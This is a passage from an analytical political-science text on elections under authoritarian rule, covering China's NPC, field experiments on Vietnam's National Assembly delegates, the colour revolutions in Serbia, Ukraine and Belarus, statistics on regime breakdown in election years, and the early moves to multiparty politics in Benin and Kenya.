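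The Standing Committee has some influence of its own. MERICS (2020), a German research institute, found that since 2015 the committee had often drafted its own bills and had "frequently vetoed" government ones. But NPC Observer counts only one bill that failed in a vote and four that the committee shelved, most recently in 2017. The committee must therefore have exercised most of its influence by revising or delaying bills. According to MERICS, the party leadership backed this larger role to get better laws and more authority for the party.

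Williamson and Magaloni point out that in China the competitors in this bargaining are parts of the government itself, whereas Gandhi and Przeworski described a ruler making concessions to opponents. An agency that loses one fight can try again next year, which gives it a reason to accept defeat. But the agencies have no independent power over the party's leaders, who control the outcome. The arrangement helps the leaders manage their subordinates more than it protects the subordinates from them. Vietnam's Communist Party allows more open conflict, since deputies can question ministers in public hearings.

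### Independent candidates and the official defence

Some Chinese citizens have tried to win local seats without the party's backing. These *independent candidates* appeared as early as 1980, and the party has changed the election rules several times in response to what officials called "excessive democracy". According to Manion, leaders in Beijing and local officials both oppose independent candidates. Election committees can leave them off the ballot, and candidates may not campaign for themselves. Voters can still write in a name, but write-in candidates made up only 0.4 percent of the deputies elected to township congresses in 2001.

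The party wants citizens to tell officials about their problems, but not to organise around them. This would explain the hostility to independent candidates, who may know their districts as well as anyone but have to recruit helpers and hold meetings to campaign. Supporters who come to the meetings discover how many others agree with them, and Kuran's work on preference falsification explains why a dictatorship would fear that.

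The changes to the rules also make the system less credible. Manion argues that a dictatorship can earn trust in its rules only by building a reputation for keeping them, and that people notice a broken rule far more than one that officials follow. Cabestan concludes that "the Party ran the show" in elections held under earlier versions of the law.

Chinese officials defend the system as *whole-process people's democracy*. They argue that democracy should not be limited to election day and that citizens also take part through consultation, contact with deputies and oversight of officials. China Daily's *Democracy sprouts from local elections* (2026) bases its case on the principle that all power belongs to the people. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes an effort to replace one-off replies to deputies' suggestions with regular dialogue.

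Some evidence supports this defence. Citizens can ask the Standing Committee to review local rules that conflict with national law, and in 2025 citizens and organisations made a record 6,705 requests, according to Changhao Wei's *2025 Recording & Review Report* (2026). One complaint concerned a Shanghai rule that denied permanent residence registration to applicants with a criminal record. The committee's legal staff found the rule unreasonable, and the city repealed it that November.

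Such reviews can give citizens relief, but they also help central leaders control local governments. Citizens have no similar way to challenge the central leaders. Officials are open about the party's role. Xinhua (2026) reported that Zhao Leji, the Standing Committee's chairman, stressed the party's leadership of the 2026 elections when he toured two provinces that September. Xi did the same when he voted.

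### Tighter control under Xi

The party has tightened its control of the NPC under Xi. It has repeatedly instructed the Standing Committee to consult the leadership on major questions, and the committee's votes on politically important bills now tend to be unanimous, according to NPC Observer. The full NPC also casts fewer dissenting votes than it used to.

The public also sees less of the process. From 2008 the NPC asked for comments on almost every major bill, but since 2020 it has passed more and more bills without prior notice (The Diplomat, *The Chinese Legislature's Hidden Agenda*, 2022). The premier no longer holds a press conference after the annual session. In March 2026 the NPC passed a law on development planning, which was the first Chinese statute to assign detailed roles to party documents and institutions, according to NPC Observer (2026).

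Deputies also now propose fewer laws. They submitted 226 bills in March 2026, down from 269 the year before and the fewest in at least two decades. More than half of the bills that proposed legislation concerned projects already in the Standing Committee's five-year plan. Deputies' "suggestions", which mostly go to government agencies, have not fallen in the same way. Their number had been rising for several terms, and the Hunan provincial government (2026) reported that the NPC received more than 7,000 in March 2026.

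Changhao Wei (2025), in *May 2025*, offers a tentative explanation. Since 2020 the Standing Committee has brought deputies together with government agencies before the session, and it helps deputies check that their proposals meet political standards. The regional delegations also seem to have vetted proposals more strictly since 2023. Bills are easier to vet than suggestions because a bill needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies, while a single deputy can submit a suggestion.

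If this is right, the party has made it harder for deputies to act together while still letting them report problems on their own. The leadership can learn through the NPC what worries people outside Beijing, but ministries that want to show that a policy has support have fewer chances to get 30 deputies to back it.

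## Vietnam's National Assembly: experiments inside a single-party parliament

In Vietnam, as in China, the Communist Party allows no opposition party and vets everyone who stands for election. But Vietnamese voters elect the national parliament directly, from more candidates than there are seats, and twice a year its delegates question ministers on television. Researchers have also run randomised experiments on the delegates, with help from a newspaper and the National Assembly's own library. In most studies of dictators' parliaments, the effect of a seat or a rule is hard to separate from the ruler's choice of who sits there. These experiments avoid that problem because the researchers choose at random which delegates receive a letter.

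### Who criticises ministers

In the 2007 election, 876 candidates competed for 493 seats. Each district had two or three seats and four to six candidates, and each voter could choose as many candidates as there were seats. State and party bodies in Hanoi nominated 165 of the candidates and sent them to run in provinces that many had never visited. Provincial election commissions nominated the other 711.

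To help the central nominees win, the authorities gave them weak opponents and fewer rivals per seat. Twelve lost anyway, all in provinces that paid more into the national budget than they got back. These defeats did not endanger the party, because its members won 91 percent of the seats and the other winners had passed the same vetting.

Malesky and Schuler (2010), in *Nodding or Needling*, examined what these delegates did in the first four query sessions, where delegates question ministers on television. They read all 776 questions and counted a question as critical if it passed negative judgment on a minister, a ministry or the government. About 31 percent of the questions were critical. For example, one delegate told the planning minister that only 20 percent of 13,474 state-funded projects were complete, and asked whether indulgence and lack of determination were to blame.

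Two-thirds of the delegates never asked anything. The most active were local nominees who worked for the assembly full time. These estimates by Malesky and Schuler allow for differences in age, education, career and province:

| Type of delegate | Number | Questions per delegate | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, full-time | 67 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Local, part-time | 273 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Central, full-time | 73 | 0.9 | 9% |
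| Central, part-time | 80 | 0.9 | 10% |

Full-time local delegates run the provincial offices that receive voters' petitions, so they hear more complaints. Full-time central delegates mostly work on committees in Hanoi and owe their careers to the people they would be criticising.

Delegates who had won narrowly also asked a larger share of critical questions than those with safe seats, which suggests pressure from voters. But the link disappeared when Malesky and Schuler had four Vietnamese journalists grade how harsh each question was, so the criticism may be partly a performance.

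Malesky and Schuler see these patterns as evidence of co-optation. The party can adjust the amount of criticism by changing the number of full-time local delegates or the competition they face. It can also rely on the votes of the majority of delegates, who stay silent. For instance, many delegates attacked a plan to merge Ha Tay province into Hanoi, but it passed.

The government cannot always rely on a majority in the assembly. In June 2010, the assembly refused to approve a 56-billion-dollar high-speed railway that the prime minister had proposed. 38 percent voted in favour, 42 percent against, and 20 percent abstained. It was the first time the assembly had rejected a proposal from the prime minister or president.

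### Publishing delegates' records

The sessions were already public, but citizens could not easily find out what their own delegate had done. News programmes showed highlights, and the authorities told journalists each week which stories they could not cover. The transcripts were online, but the files were hard to find and ran to 200 pages or more. In a national survey in 2012, 43 percent of respondents said they sometimes watched the sessions and only 4 percent said they watched all of them.

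For *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Malesky, Schuler and Tran made this information about some delegates easy to find. They excluded Politburo members, chose 144 delegates at random, and kept 318 as a comparison group. VietnamNet, the country's leading online newspaper, published a web page on each of the 144 between January and May 2010.

When the assembly met, the newspaper hand-delivered a letter to each of these delegates, telling them that their page had a large audience. It then posted their speeches and questions, with a scorecard updated daily. The scorecard showed how often they had spoken, how many of their questions criticised the government, how many concerned their constituents, and how they compared with other delegates.

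In a democracy, publicity like this should make politicians work harder, because voters can remove those who do badly. Malesky and colleagues expected a different effect in Vietnam. Party leaders may welcome frank advice when few people are following closely, but fear it in front of a large audience. Delegates who know this have reason to keep quiet once their words are easy to find.

The researchers compared how much each group's behaviour had changed since the previous session. On average, publicity had no detectable effect on the number of questions delegates asked or on the share that were critical. Relative to the comparison group, the treated delegates' questions rose by 0.02 per person and the critical share by about one percentage point.

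Malesky and colleagues then looked at whether the effect depended on how many people in a delegate's province could read the pages. Internet subscriptions ranged from 0.2 per 100 residents in rural Thai Binh to 8.6 in Hanoi. If *s* is the number of subscriptions per 100 residents, they estimated the effect of publicity on the number of questions as roughly

0.27 − 0.18*s*.

At 8 subscriptions, about the level in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, this means just over one fewer question per delegate. The share of critical questions fell by about 12 percentage points. But the average delegate came from a province with only about 1.3 subscriptions, where the formula gives almost no effect.

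In well-connected provinces, delegates with web pages gave more speeches in debates on bills, which are mostly technical and do not challenge a minister directly. They seem to have moved from risky work to safe work that the public could also see.

In *Sunshine Works*, a World Bank comment on the experiment, Anderson (2013) objects to giving so much weight to a few provinces. He points out that the same estimates predict a small positive, but statistically insignificant, effect of publicity for more than 80 percent of delegates. He also notes that the two groups differed before the experiment began, and that delegates in provinces with more internet access were otherwise more critical.

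Malesky and colleagues repeated their analysis allowing for the initial differences and got similar results. However, they could not randomly assign internet access, so something else about Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City may explain the delegates' silence there. For example, both cities' party secretaries sit on the Politburo and may have had more reason to control their delegates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that publicity did not make delegates bolder, but weaker evidence that it frightened them.

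The web pages may also have hurt careers. Across all provinces, not only the well-connected ones, treated delegates were about 10 percentage points less likely to keep their seats in the 2011 election, mainly because the authorities renominated fewer of them. The difference is large, since only about 36 percent of delegates could expect to be renominated, but chance alone would produce a gap in nominations of that size about 7 times in 100.

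Voters do not seem to have been responsible. Turnout and spoiled ballots were similar in the districts of treated and untreated delegates. Among those who ran again, treated delegates who had asked more questions tended to get harder districts, while untreated delegates who had asked more got slightly easier ones. Malesky and colleagues interpret this as punishment for criticising ministers in public, but call the evidence tentative because delegates chose how much to say. Keeping quiet did not clearly help treated delegates win renomination, so party officials may have disliked the publicity itself.

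### Telling delegates what people want

Later experiments gave information to delegates instead of to the public. *Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes* (Todd, Malesky and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2018 experiment in which some delegates learned what citizens thought about a bill and others learned what firms thought. Delegates who learned citizens' views prepared more for the debate and were 11 percentage points more likely to speak, from a baseline of 41 percent. The evidence on what they said was mixed. Learning firms' views had no clear effect, perhaps because businesses have other ways to reach the government.

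Malesky, Todd and Tran repeated the experiment in 2019 to find out why delegates respond (*Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, 2022). The assembly was about to debate a new Labour Code, which divided workers and employers. Two large national surveys had asked citizens and firms about its clauses. For example, 16 percent of citizens and 40 percent of firms wanted to make workers give notice before ending a contract. The researchers turned each province's answers into a one-page graphic.

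They then randomly divided 470 delegates into groups. A control group of 158 received the assembly's ordinary research on the bill. The others received a graphic about either citizens or firms, with one of two cover letters. One letter mentioned "increasingly competitive elections" and said that voters or businesses were following the debates. The other said that the party and the assembly wanted laws to reflect people's opinions, and cited an official resolution.

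Citizens' views combined with the election letter had the largest effect. Of the delegates who received both, 53 percent spoke, compared with 41 percent of the control group. After adjusting for the type of delegate and for how many colleagues in the same province had received letters, Malesky and colleagues estimated the difference at 15 percentage points. These delegates were also about 13 points more likely to criticise a proposed amendment. Delegates who received citizens' views with the party letter were only 5 points more likely to speak, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither letter had a clear effect when it came with the views of firms.

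Malesky and colleagues conclude that elections, not instructions from above, make delegates respond to citizens. The experiment gives stronger evidence that elections have this effect than that instructions do not. Among delegates who received citizens' views, 53 percent spoke after the election letter and 44 percent after the party letter. With 80 and 72 delegates in the two groups, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three if the two letters had the same effect. The party letter may also have been less new to delegates, who presumably hear often that the party wants them to listen to the people.

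The finding on the law itself is weaker still. About 19 percent of delegates in the most responsive group made a suggestion that appeared in the final Labour Code, compared with 12 percent of the control group. But Malesky and colleagues counted silent delegates as having made no successful suggestion, so a group that speaks more will score higher even if its speeches don't influence the law. They also added this measure after registering their study plan.

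### Why a safe seat is not safe enough

The election letter worked better on delegates from safe seats than on those with narrow majorities, the opposite of what to expect if delegates feared losing their seats. Together with citizens' views, the letter raised speaking by 22 percentage points among delegates from safe seats and by only 4 points among the rest. The effect was 31 points for central nominees and 8 for local ones.

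Malesky and colleagues suggest that these delegates wanted a landslide because party leaders treat a high vote as a sign that someone deserves promotion. Newspapers print the vote shares of prominent politicians. When a paper printed one official's share as 68.32 percent instead of 86.32, the error put him behind two other leaders, and he demanded a correction. In 2016, 94 percent of the delegates who ran again won, so for most of them only the size of the victory was in doubt.

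This explanation fits the idea that elections give the ruler information about subordinates. It also explains how an election can influence politicians when voters have almost no power to remove them. But Malesky and colleagues thought of it only after seeing the results, and the evidence for it comes from small groups. The experiment included only 95 central nominees, split among four kinds of letter and a control group.

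### Advice in private, blame in public

Delegates gave about 87 percent of their speeches on the Labour Code in caucuses, which are meetings of delegates from several provinces. The public cannot watch these meetings or read the transcripts. This, along with the silence that publicity may have caused in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, suggests that the assembly informs the leadership partly because the public is not watching closely. A simpler reason for some of the gap between caucus and floor speeches is that only floor debates have a time limit.

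It is less clear how much the leaders learn. In the Labour Code experiment, delegates passed on survey results that the leadership could have read for itself. The party also has other sources of information, as Dimitrov found that Bulgaria's ruling party did. A delegate can add an argument about a particular clause, and a sign that someone with a career to lose thinks the complaint is worth raising.

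The party televises the questioning of ministers, and Paul Schuler, who worked on the first two studies, has since argued that these debates are partly a display for the public. The party leaves much of the daily government work to the prime minister and the ministries. As Williamson and Magaloni summarise his argument, hearings tend to target the ministries that the party controls least. They help the party supervise those ministries, and they influence whom the public blames when policy fails. Delegates mostly avoid matters that the party controls closely, so viewers see a party united on the main questions and ministers answering for the rest.

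Schuler also has evidence that this helps the party. In survey experiments, Vietnamese citizens became more supportive of the party and less inclined to protest when he reminded them of the assembly's role. The pattern of delegates' questions also fits this account. During the 2008 economic crisis, delegates asked the finance minister 87 questions, 58 percent of them critical.

But some debates were more critical than a display of unity required. In June 2009, delegates pressed the deputy prime minister over a decision to let a Chinese company mine bauxite, which General Vo Nguyen Giap, a hero of Vietnam's wars, had publicly opposed. The party then promised the assembly regular reports on the project. When the assembly rejected the railway a year later, it was a public defeat for the prime minister, although it could also have suited party leaders who wanted him weakened.

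The two accounts are compatible if they apply to different parts of the assembly's work. Leaders can better hear objections in closed caucuses, while they can still change a bill, and better direct anger at a minister in televised sessions. The 2010 experiment involved the televised sessions, where a delegate has to criticise the government convincingly without appearing to criticise the party.

Vietnam elected a new assembly in 2026. The number of central nominees who lose is one measure of how much choice the party leaves to voters. Twelve lost in 2007, 10 in 2011 and 15 out of 193 in 2016. But if Malesky and colleagues are right about promotion, even an election in which no central nominee lost could make delegates pay attention to citizens, as long as the party published the vote shares and cared about them.

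## Serbia, Ukraine and Belarus: stolen elections and revolt

The ruling parties of China and Vietnam vet every candidate, so no election there can produce an opposition winner. A ruler who lets real opponents run takes a bigger risk. If they win, or many people believe they have, the ruler must leave or falsify the result, and fraud can bring crowds onto the streets.

Thompson and Kuntz (2005), in *More than Just the Final Straw*, define a *stolen election* as one in which the regime blocks an opposition victory, real or perceived, by blatantly manipulating the count or annulling the result. In an *electoral revolution*, mass protest after such an election brings down the ruler. Serbia had one in 2000. Protests over rigged elections then forced out the presidents of Georgia in 2003 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. In Ukraine in 2004, they stopped the outgoing president from installing his chosen successor.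 Scholars call these events the *colour revolutions*.

### Serbia in 2000

Slobodan Milošević had dominated Serbian politics since the late 1980s. By 2000 he was president of Yugoslavia, which then consisted only of Serbia and Montenegro. His term ran until July 2001, but he called an early election for 24 September 2000. NATO had bombed the country the year before over its abuses in Kosovo, and according to *The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions* (Way 2008), Milošević feared that the damaged electricity grid would fail in the coming winter. He also seems to have expected to win.

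Milošević had survived large protests before. In the winter of 1996 to 1997, hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in Belgrade for 88 days because he had denied the opposition its victories in local elections. He eventually accepted the local results but stayed in office, and the opposition parties went back to quarrelling. After Serbia lost control of Kosovo in June 1999, the opposition organised daily marches, but these had petered out by mid-December. Protests in the spring of 2000 also shrank, and they did not revive when police raided an opposition broadcasting centre that May.

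For the election, most of the opposition united behind one candidate, Vojislav Koštunica. Zoran Đinđić, the leader of the Democratic Party, supported him despite their long animosity. Koštunica had a reputation as an honest man and a nationalist, so he had a better chance of beating Milošević. Volunteers collected results from the polling stations so the opposition could make its own count, as activists in East Germany had done in May 1989. By this count, Koštunica had won outright. The official count put him ahead but just short of half the votes, which meant a run-off, and he refused to take part.

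On 5 October hundreds of thousands of people gathered in Belgrade. The best-known group was Otpor, a youth movement trained in nonviolent protest, but Way points out that the opposition also relied on force. Young people with petrol bombs set fire to the federal parliament, and police and army veterans had formed armed groups to seize important buildings. The police and army stood aside, and Milošević conceded defeat the next day.

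The security forces had little reason to fight for Milošević. Serbia had lost four wars and was far behind in paying state wages. Many in the security services thought he would soon lose power, and they wanted to protect themselves and their organisations under the next government. When the opposition sought a deal, they were ready to make one.

### Why fraud brings people out together

Many Serbs had wanted Milošević gone for years, but they faced a *collective action problem*. One more protester will not bring down a ruler, and people who stay at home benefit too if he falls. Protesters also risk arrest, and the risk to each is greater when the crowd is small. Suppose the police can arrest 500 people in a day. In a crowd of 1,000, each person has a 1 in 2 chance of arrest, but in a crowd of 200,000 the chance is 1 in 400. Many people would join a large crowd if they were sure it would form,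 but in a dictatorship they can't easily coordinate in advance.

A stolen election helps people revolt because it gives them a reason and a time to act without anyone arranging it. *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2016) quotes the political scientist Joshua Tucker: "For once, the entire country is experiencing the same act of abuse simultaneously". A driver who resists a corrupt policeman does so alone, but millions of voters learn about a falsified result within a day or two, and each can guess that the others are angry.

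Thompson and Kuntz add that the vote reveals how many people oppose the ruler, which undoes some of the preference falsification that Kuran described. The campaign has also raised people's hopes, so they are angrier when the regime takes the victory away. Some feel a duty to protest that outweighs the temptation to leave it to others. The campaign also leaves the opposition with a leader, volunteers and a network of observers, which it can use to organise protests.

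A stolen election also shows officials and officers that the ruler has lost much of the public, and many would rather switch sides early than late. But the election limits what they can do, because it has produced a winner. In the Philippines in 1986, officers rebelled after President Ferdinand Marcos stole an election from Corazon Aquino. They had hoped to set up a military government, but they depended too much on Aquino's popular mandate to do so.

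Thompson and Kuntz argue that stolen elections can bring down regimes that would otherwise have survived. Their best evidence is that Serbs overthrew Milošević after he stole the 2000 election, but not after they lost a war or saw the police silence a broadcaster. The protests of 1996 are harder for them to explain, because he had stolen local elections that year and stayed in power. One difference is that in 1996 he could hand over some town halls and still be president, whereas in 2000 the stolen office was his own. His regime was also poorer and more isolated by then, so the comparison cannot show how much the kind of election mattered.

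Stolen elections do not always cause an uprising. In Burma in 1990, the army refused to accept an opposition landslide, and hardly anyone protested. Thompson and Kuntz attribute this to fear, because soldiers had massacred demonstrators two years earlier. They also think Burmese voters felt less robbed of a right because they had no recent experience of contested elections.

### Ukraine in 2004

By 2002 the approval rating of Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, was in single digits. Tape recordings had linked him to the murder of a journalist, Georgi Gongadze, but the protests that followed had died down without removing him. In 2004 he backed Viktor Yanukovych as his successor, against a former prime minister, Viktor Yushchenko. Somebody poisoned Yushchenko during the campaign. Thompson and Kuntz treat the poisoning as an attempt at manipulation that backfired and strengthened him. In the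 first round Yushchenko won 39.9 percent of the vote and Yanukovych 39.3 percent.

Yanukovych officially won the November presidential run-off. Yushchenko's supporters occupied the centre of Kyiv for about three weeks. The Supreme Court annulled the result during the occupation, and Yushchenko won the repeat vote in December.

The protesters were well supplied. According to Way, Yushchenko's campaign had an estimated 100 million dollars or more, much of it from Ukrainian business owners. The money paid for thousands of video cameras to record violations at polling stations, and for tents and camp kitchens in Kyiv. Foreign donors provided only about 2 percent of the resources of Pora, Ukraine's equivalent of Otpor, although Russian commentators often blamed the revolution on the West.

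Ukraine's security forces were larger and better paid than Serbia's. They were unwilling or unable to clear the streets, but they stayed together and guarded government buildings. Way thinks this is why the opposition needed such a large and long protest. A year earlier in Georgia, the police had gone unpaid for three months, and the opposition walked into parliament with almost no resistance.

### Opposition technique or a weak regime?

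Activists from successful revolutions trained people in other countries. Slovaks and Romanians passed on their experience to Serbs, Serbs to Georgians, and Georgians to Ukrainians. Beissinger (2007), in *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena*, calls such events *modular*, meaning that people act largely by copying others who have succeeded.

Bunce and Wolchik, in *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries*, compare eleven elections held between 1998 and 2008 in nine countries, using more than 200 interviews. The opposition took power after six, and the ruler or a chosen successor kept it after the other five. In *Debating the Color Revolutions* (2009), they credit the victories mostly to the opposition, which united, ran ambitious campaigns, registered new voters, got people to the polls and monitored the vote. These efforts mattered most in close elections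 such as those in Serbia and Ukraine.

Way doubts that example was so important. When several cars pull into a petrol station one after another, he writes, the drivers may be copying each other, but more likely each has run out of petrol. Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan all held their elections on the normal schedule, and observers had seen trouble coming for the rulers of Georgia and Ukraine for years. The size of the protests was also a poor guide to who would fall, as his examples show:

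| Protest | Size of crowd | Security forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia, 1996 | 100,000 to 200,000 | Had won a war two years earlier | Ruler survived |
| Serbia, 2000 | Hundreds of thousands | Had lost four wars, wages in arrears | Ruler fell |
| Georgia, 2003 | Tens of thousands | Police unpaid for three months | Ruler fell |
| Ukraine, 2004 | Very large, for three weeks | Well paid, but did not attack protesters | Chosen successor lost |
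| Kyrgyzstan, 2005 | About 10,000 in the capital | Severely underpaid | Ruler fell |

Way argues that a post-communist ruler is more secure if the country has weak ties to the West and the regime has at least one of three strengths:

- a single, well-established ruling party;
- security forces that have won a major conflict;
- control over the economy, through state ownership or through oil and gas.

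Close ties to the West weakened Milošević because they brought sanctions and bombing, which left him without money for wages and favours. In the former Soviet Union, where Western pressure was lighter, the strength of the regime mattered more. Kuchma had no ruling party in Ukraine, and almost all the leaders of the revolution against him had been his allies a few years earlier.

Bunce and Wolchik reply that even very weak regimes can last a long time. Beissinger (2009), in *Debating the Color Revolutions*, adds that regime weakness cannot explain why so many oppositions tried the same thing in so few years or why their revolutions looked so alike.

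Serbia offers evidence for both explanations, the regime's weakness and the opposition's methods. The regime was already bankrupt and defeated in December 1999, when the opposition's marches faded, so weakness does not explain why Milošević fell in October 2000 rather than earlier. But a united opposition and a careful vote count could not by themselves have made the police stand aside. The opposition's methods better explain how it won votes, proved fraud and gathered a crowd, but how the security forces then behaved had more to do with the regime's weakness.

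### Belarus in 2020

Belarus is a good test because its opposition followed the model closely and failed twice. Before the 2006 election, the main opposition leaders agreed on a single candidate to run against Alyaksandr Lukashenka, who had been president since 1994, and took advice from Serbs, Slovaks and Ukrainians. After the vote, protesters put up tents, as in Kyiv, but they never came close to removing him.

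Way attributed this failure to Lukashenka's control of the economy. The state controlled about 80 percent of it and employed much of the population on short-term contracts, so opposition activists were often out of work and without business owners to finance them. Cheap Russian gas helped prevent a severe economic crisis. But Way thought Lukashenka was vulnerable, because he had no ruling party to keep his allies loyal. In 2004, for example, the head of the KGB, the security service, had met with protesters in apparent sympathy.

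In August 2020, Lukashenka faced a much more popular challenger. The authorities had jailed or excluded his best-known rivals, but they let Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya run in place of her imprisoned husband. The other main opposition campaigns united behind her. Officials announced that Lukashenka had won about 80 percent of the vote and Tsikhanouskaya about 10 percent. Many voters did not believe it, and some had sent photographs of their ballots to an independent project that compared them with official counts.

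The protests were the largest in the country's history and continued for months. The police beat demonstrators and arrested thousands in the first days. Some officers resigned, but the security forces as a whole stayed loyal. Workers at several state factories went on strike, but managers could threaten them with dismissal and the strikes faded. Russia gave Lukashenka a loan and offered to send police if he needed them. Tsikhanouskaya went into exile, and Lukashenka remained president.

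Belarusians had the same grievance at the same time, as Tucker's argument requires, and they overcame much of the problem of acting together. They still could not remove Lukashenka, which supports Way's emphasis on the regime. Way's theory fits the strikes especially well, since a government that employs most people can punish them without sending anyone to prison. It fits the security forces less well, because they had won no war and had no strong party behind them, yet they held together against far larger crowds than those that brought down the presidents of Georgia and Kyrgyzstan. The theory also does not explain why so many more people protested in 2020 than in 2006, when Lukashenka was already in power and the economy was much the same. Way says that it leaves out factors such as a ruler's popularity.

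### How dangerous is an election year?

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they are weak evidence of how risky an ordinary election is. Knutsen and colleagues measured this risk with data on 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries between 1946 and 2008. They counted a regime as having broken down whenever one ruling group lost power to another, including through a coup or a change from one dictatorship to the next.

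Only 10 percent of the years in the data had an election for president or another chief executive, but 35 percent of the 199 breakdowns happened in those years. The average regime therefore had roughly an 18 percent chance of breaking down in a year with such an election, and less than 4 percent in any other year. Including parliamentary elections, 22 percent of the years had an election, and 50 percent of the breakdowns happened in those years.

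Knutsen and colleagues estimated that a regime's risk of breakdown was seven times higher in a year with an executive election than in a year without one. The estimate allows for ways in which regimes that hold elections may differ from others, such as wealth, age and the size of the army.

Some of these breakdowns were coups. In Guatemala in March 1982, the military regime's candidate won an election that many people thought was fraudulent. Protests and violence followed, and officers seized power the same month. Knutsen and colleagues suggest that protests after an election can show officers that the ruler is unpopular, or make them fear a revolution if they do nothing. But they note the coup in Guatemala may have been coming anyway, since parts of the army had perhaps already turned against the ruler.

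The same problem affects the statistics. Milošević called an election because he was already in trouble, and if many rulers do this, troubled regimes will break down in election years even if elections do no harm. Knutsen and colleagues therefore looked at elections in other dictatorships, especially neighbouring ones. A country is more likely to hold an election when its neighbours do, for reasons unrelated to its own ruler's troubles. When they used only the variation in election timing predicted by other countries' elections, they still found that elections raised the risk of breakdown.

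This method assumes that a neighbour's election does not threaten the ruler in some other way. If Beissinger is right about the colour revolutions, it sometimes does, because a successful revolt next door gives people an example to copy. Knutsen and colleagues tried to address this by controlling for recent breakdowns in the region, and they still found the effect, though with less certainty. They also calculated that an overlooked cause would have to be very strong to explain away the short-run danger.

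They expected elections to help rulers in the long run, because elections show where opponents live, give the ruling party practice in organising supporters and make the regime look more legitimate. Mexico's PRI is their example. To separate the short-run effect from the long-run one, they assumed that the first halves every year and the second every eight years. After five years, 3 percent of the short-run effect and 65 percent of the long-run effect remain.

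Suppose an election at first adds 4 units of risk through the short-run effect and takes away 1 through the long-run effect. The net change after *t* years is then

4 × 2^(−*t*) − 2^(−*t*/8).

This is 3 in the election year, about 0.2 after two years and about −0.3 after three. From then on, the ruler is a little safer than if there had been no election.

A model that did not assume how the effects fade gave a similar pattern. The yearly risk was a little over 4 percent in an election year and fell by almost two-thirds over the next seven years. The stabilising effect outweighed the danger after about six years for executive elections, and after about four when other elections were included. *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2017) reports that dictatorships have held an election every five years on average. Many rulers would therefore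 benefit only briefly before the next dangerous vote.

The long-run benefit is also much less certain than the short-run danger. It disappeared in most of the tests that used other countries' elections, and a fairly modest overlooked cause could explain it. Both effects appeared clearly only in elections that opposition parties could legally contest, as the collective action argument would predict, since voters in a single-list election have no opposition victory to defend.

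Allowing competition does not seem to make a dictatorship fragile in general. Brownlee found in *Portents of Pluralism* that, among 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004, those with competitive elections were not especially likely to lose power, but when they did, an electoral democracy was more likely to follow. This fits the results of Knutsen and colleagues if the danger is concentrated around election day and most regimes survive it.

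### Why rulers take the risk

A ruler who cancels an election avoids the danger of election day, but people also learn of a cancellation all at once. Thompson and Kuntz argue that where people have voted in contested elections for years, even manipulated ones, they come to see voting as a right that the government cannot take away. Cancelling also ends the hope of removing the ruler peacefully, which gives moderate opponents less reason to stay off the streets. In the winter of 1991 to 1992, Algeria's army stepped in to stop an Islamist party from winning a parliamentary election. A civil war followed, even though Algerians had only briefly had competitive elections. A ruler who depends on foreign aid may also lose it by cancelling an election.

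Most rulers instead try to avoid having to steal the result. They keep strong rivals off the ballot, control television or divide the opposition long before the vote. Thompson and Kuntz think crude fraud is a last resort for rulers whose subtler methods have failed. They also argue that Ukraine's opposition would have achieved little by boycotting the 2004 election, because an easy victory for Yanukovych would have discouraged people and nobody could have said he had stolen the presidency from Yushchenko.

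Tanzania's election of 29 October 2025 casts doubt on this reasoning. The same party has governed the country since independence. Before the vote, the authorities disqualified the main opposition party, Chadema, and its leader, Tundu Lissu, was in jail on a treason charge. President Samia Suluhu Hassan therefore faced no serious opponent, and officials announced she had won about 98 percent of the vote. But protests broke out in Dar es Salaam and other cities on election day, before there was any result to dispute. The government imposed a curfew and cut off the internet. Security forces shot at protesters and, by many estimates, killed hundreds of people, although the number is disputed.

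Hassan took the oath of office within days. The ruling party did not split, and the police and army obeyed her, as Way would expect in a country with such a long-established party. Excluding her rivals had spared her a disputed vote count but had not prevented an uprising. Although the protesters had no stolen victory to defend, they shared a grievance and all knew the election date in advance.

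## Benin and Kenya: foreign pressure and the spread of multiparty elections after 1990

Unlike Milošević and Kuchma, many African rulers did not have to face legal opposition parties in elections until the early 1990s. In 1989, 29 sub-Saharan African states allowed only one party by law, and by 1994 none did, according to Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010). Few of their rulers had wanted the change, but most depended on foreign aid, and Western governments that had long supported friendly one-party rulers against the Soviet Union were now asking for elections.

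Under foreign pressure, Mathieu Kérékou of Benin and Daniel arap Moi of Kenya both agreed to allow multiparty elections. Kérékou lost power at the first election, while Moi kept it for another eleven years.

### Kérékou's bankrupt state

Kérékou, an army officer, took power in a coup in 1972 and turned Benin into a Marxist one-party state with uncontested elections. By the early 1980s his economic programme had failed, and partial reforms did not fix it. At the end of the decade the state-owned banks collapsed and the government could no longer pay its teachers and civil servants. Strikes by students and public employees spread during 1989. In December Kérékou renounced Marxism and agreed to hold a national conference on the country's future.

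About 500 delegates met in Cotonou in February 1990, among them politicians, trade unionists, clergy and returned exiles. They declared the conference sovereign, making its decisions binding on the government. They also chose Nicéphore Soglo, a former World Bank official, as prime minister. Kérékou stayed on as president with much less power. In March 1991 he lost the presidential run-off to Soglo with 32 percent of the vote. The interim authorities granted him immunity from prosecution, and he left office peacefully.

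Leventoğlu and colleagues cite Benin as a case in which a ruler gave up power after an election showed him how unpopular he was. But in their model, a ruler whom everyone already thinks weak and unpopular avoids elections to keep his unpopularity hidden. They describe Kérékou this way by the late 1980s, so they still need to explain why he held an election. He may no longer have had a choice once the conference had met. He also needed foreign money, and their model does not cover elections that foreign governments impose.

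### Moi changes the law and wins

Moi was in a stronger position, because Kenya was not bankrupt and the American armed forces used its ports and airfields. Kenya had been a one-party state by law since 1982. In July 1990 the authorities arrested two former ministers who had called for more parties. Riots followed, and the police killed at least 20 people, but Moi kept the one-party law.
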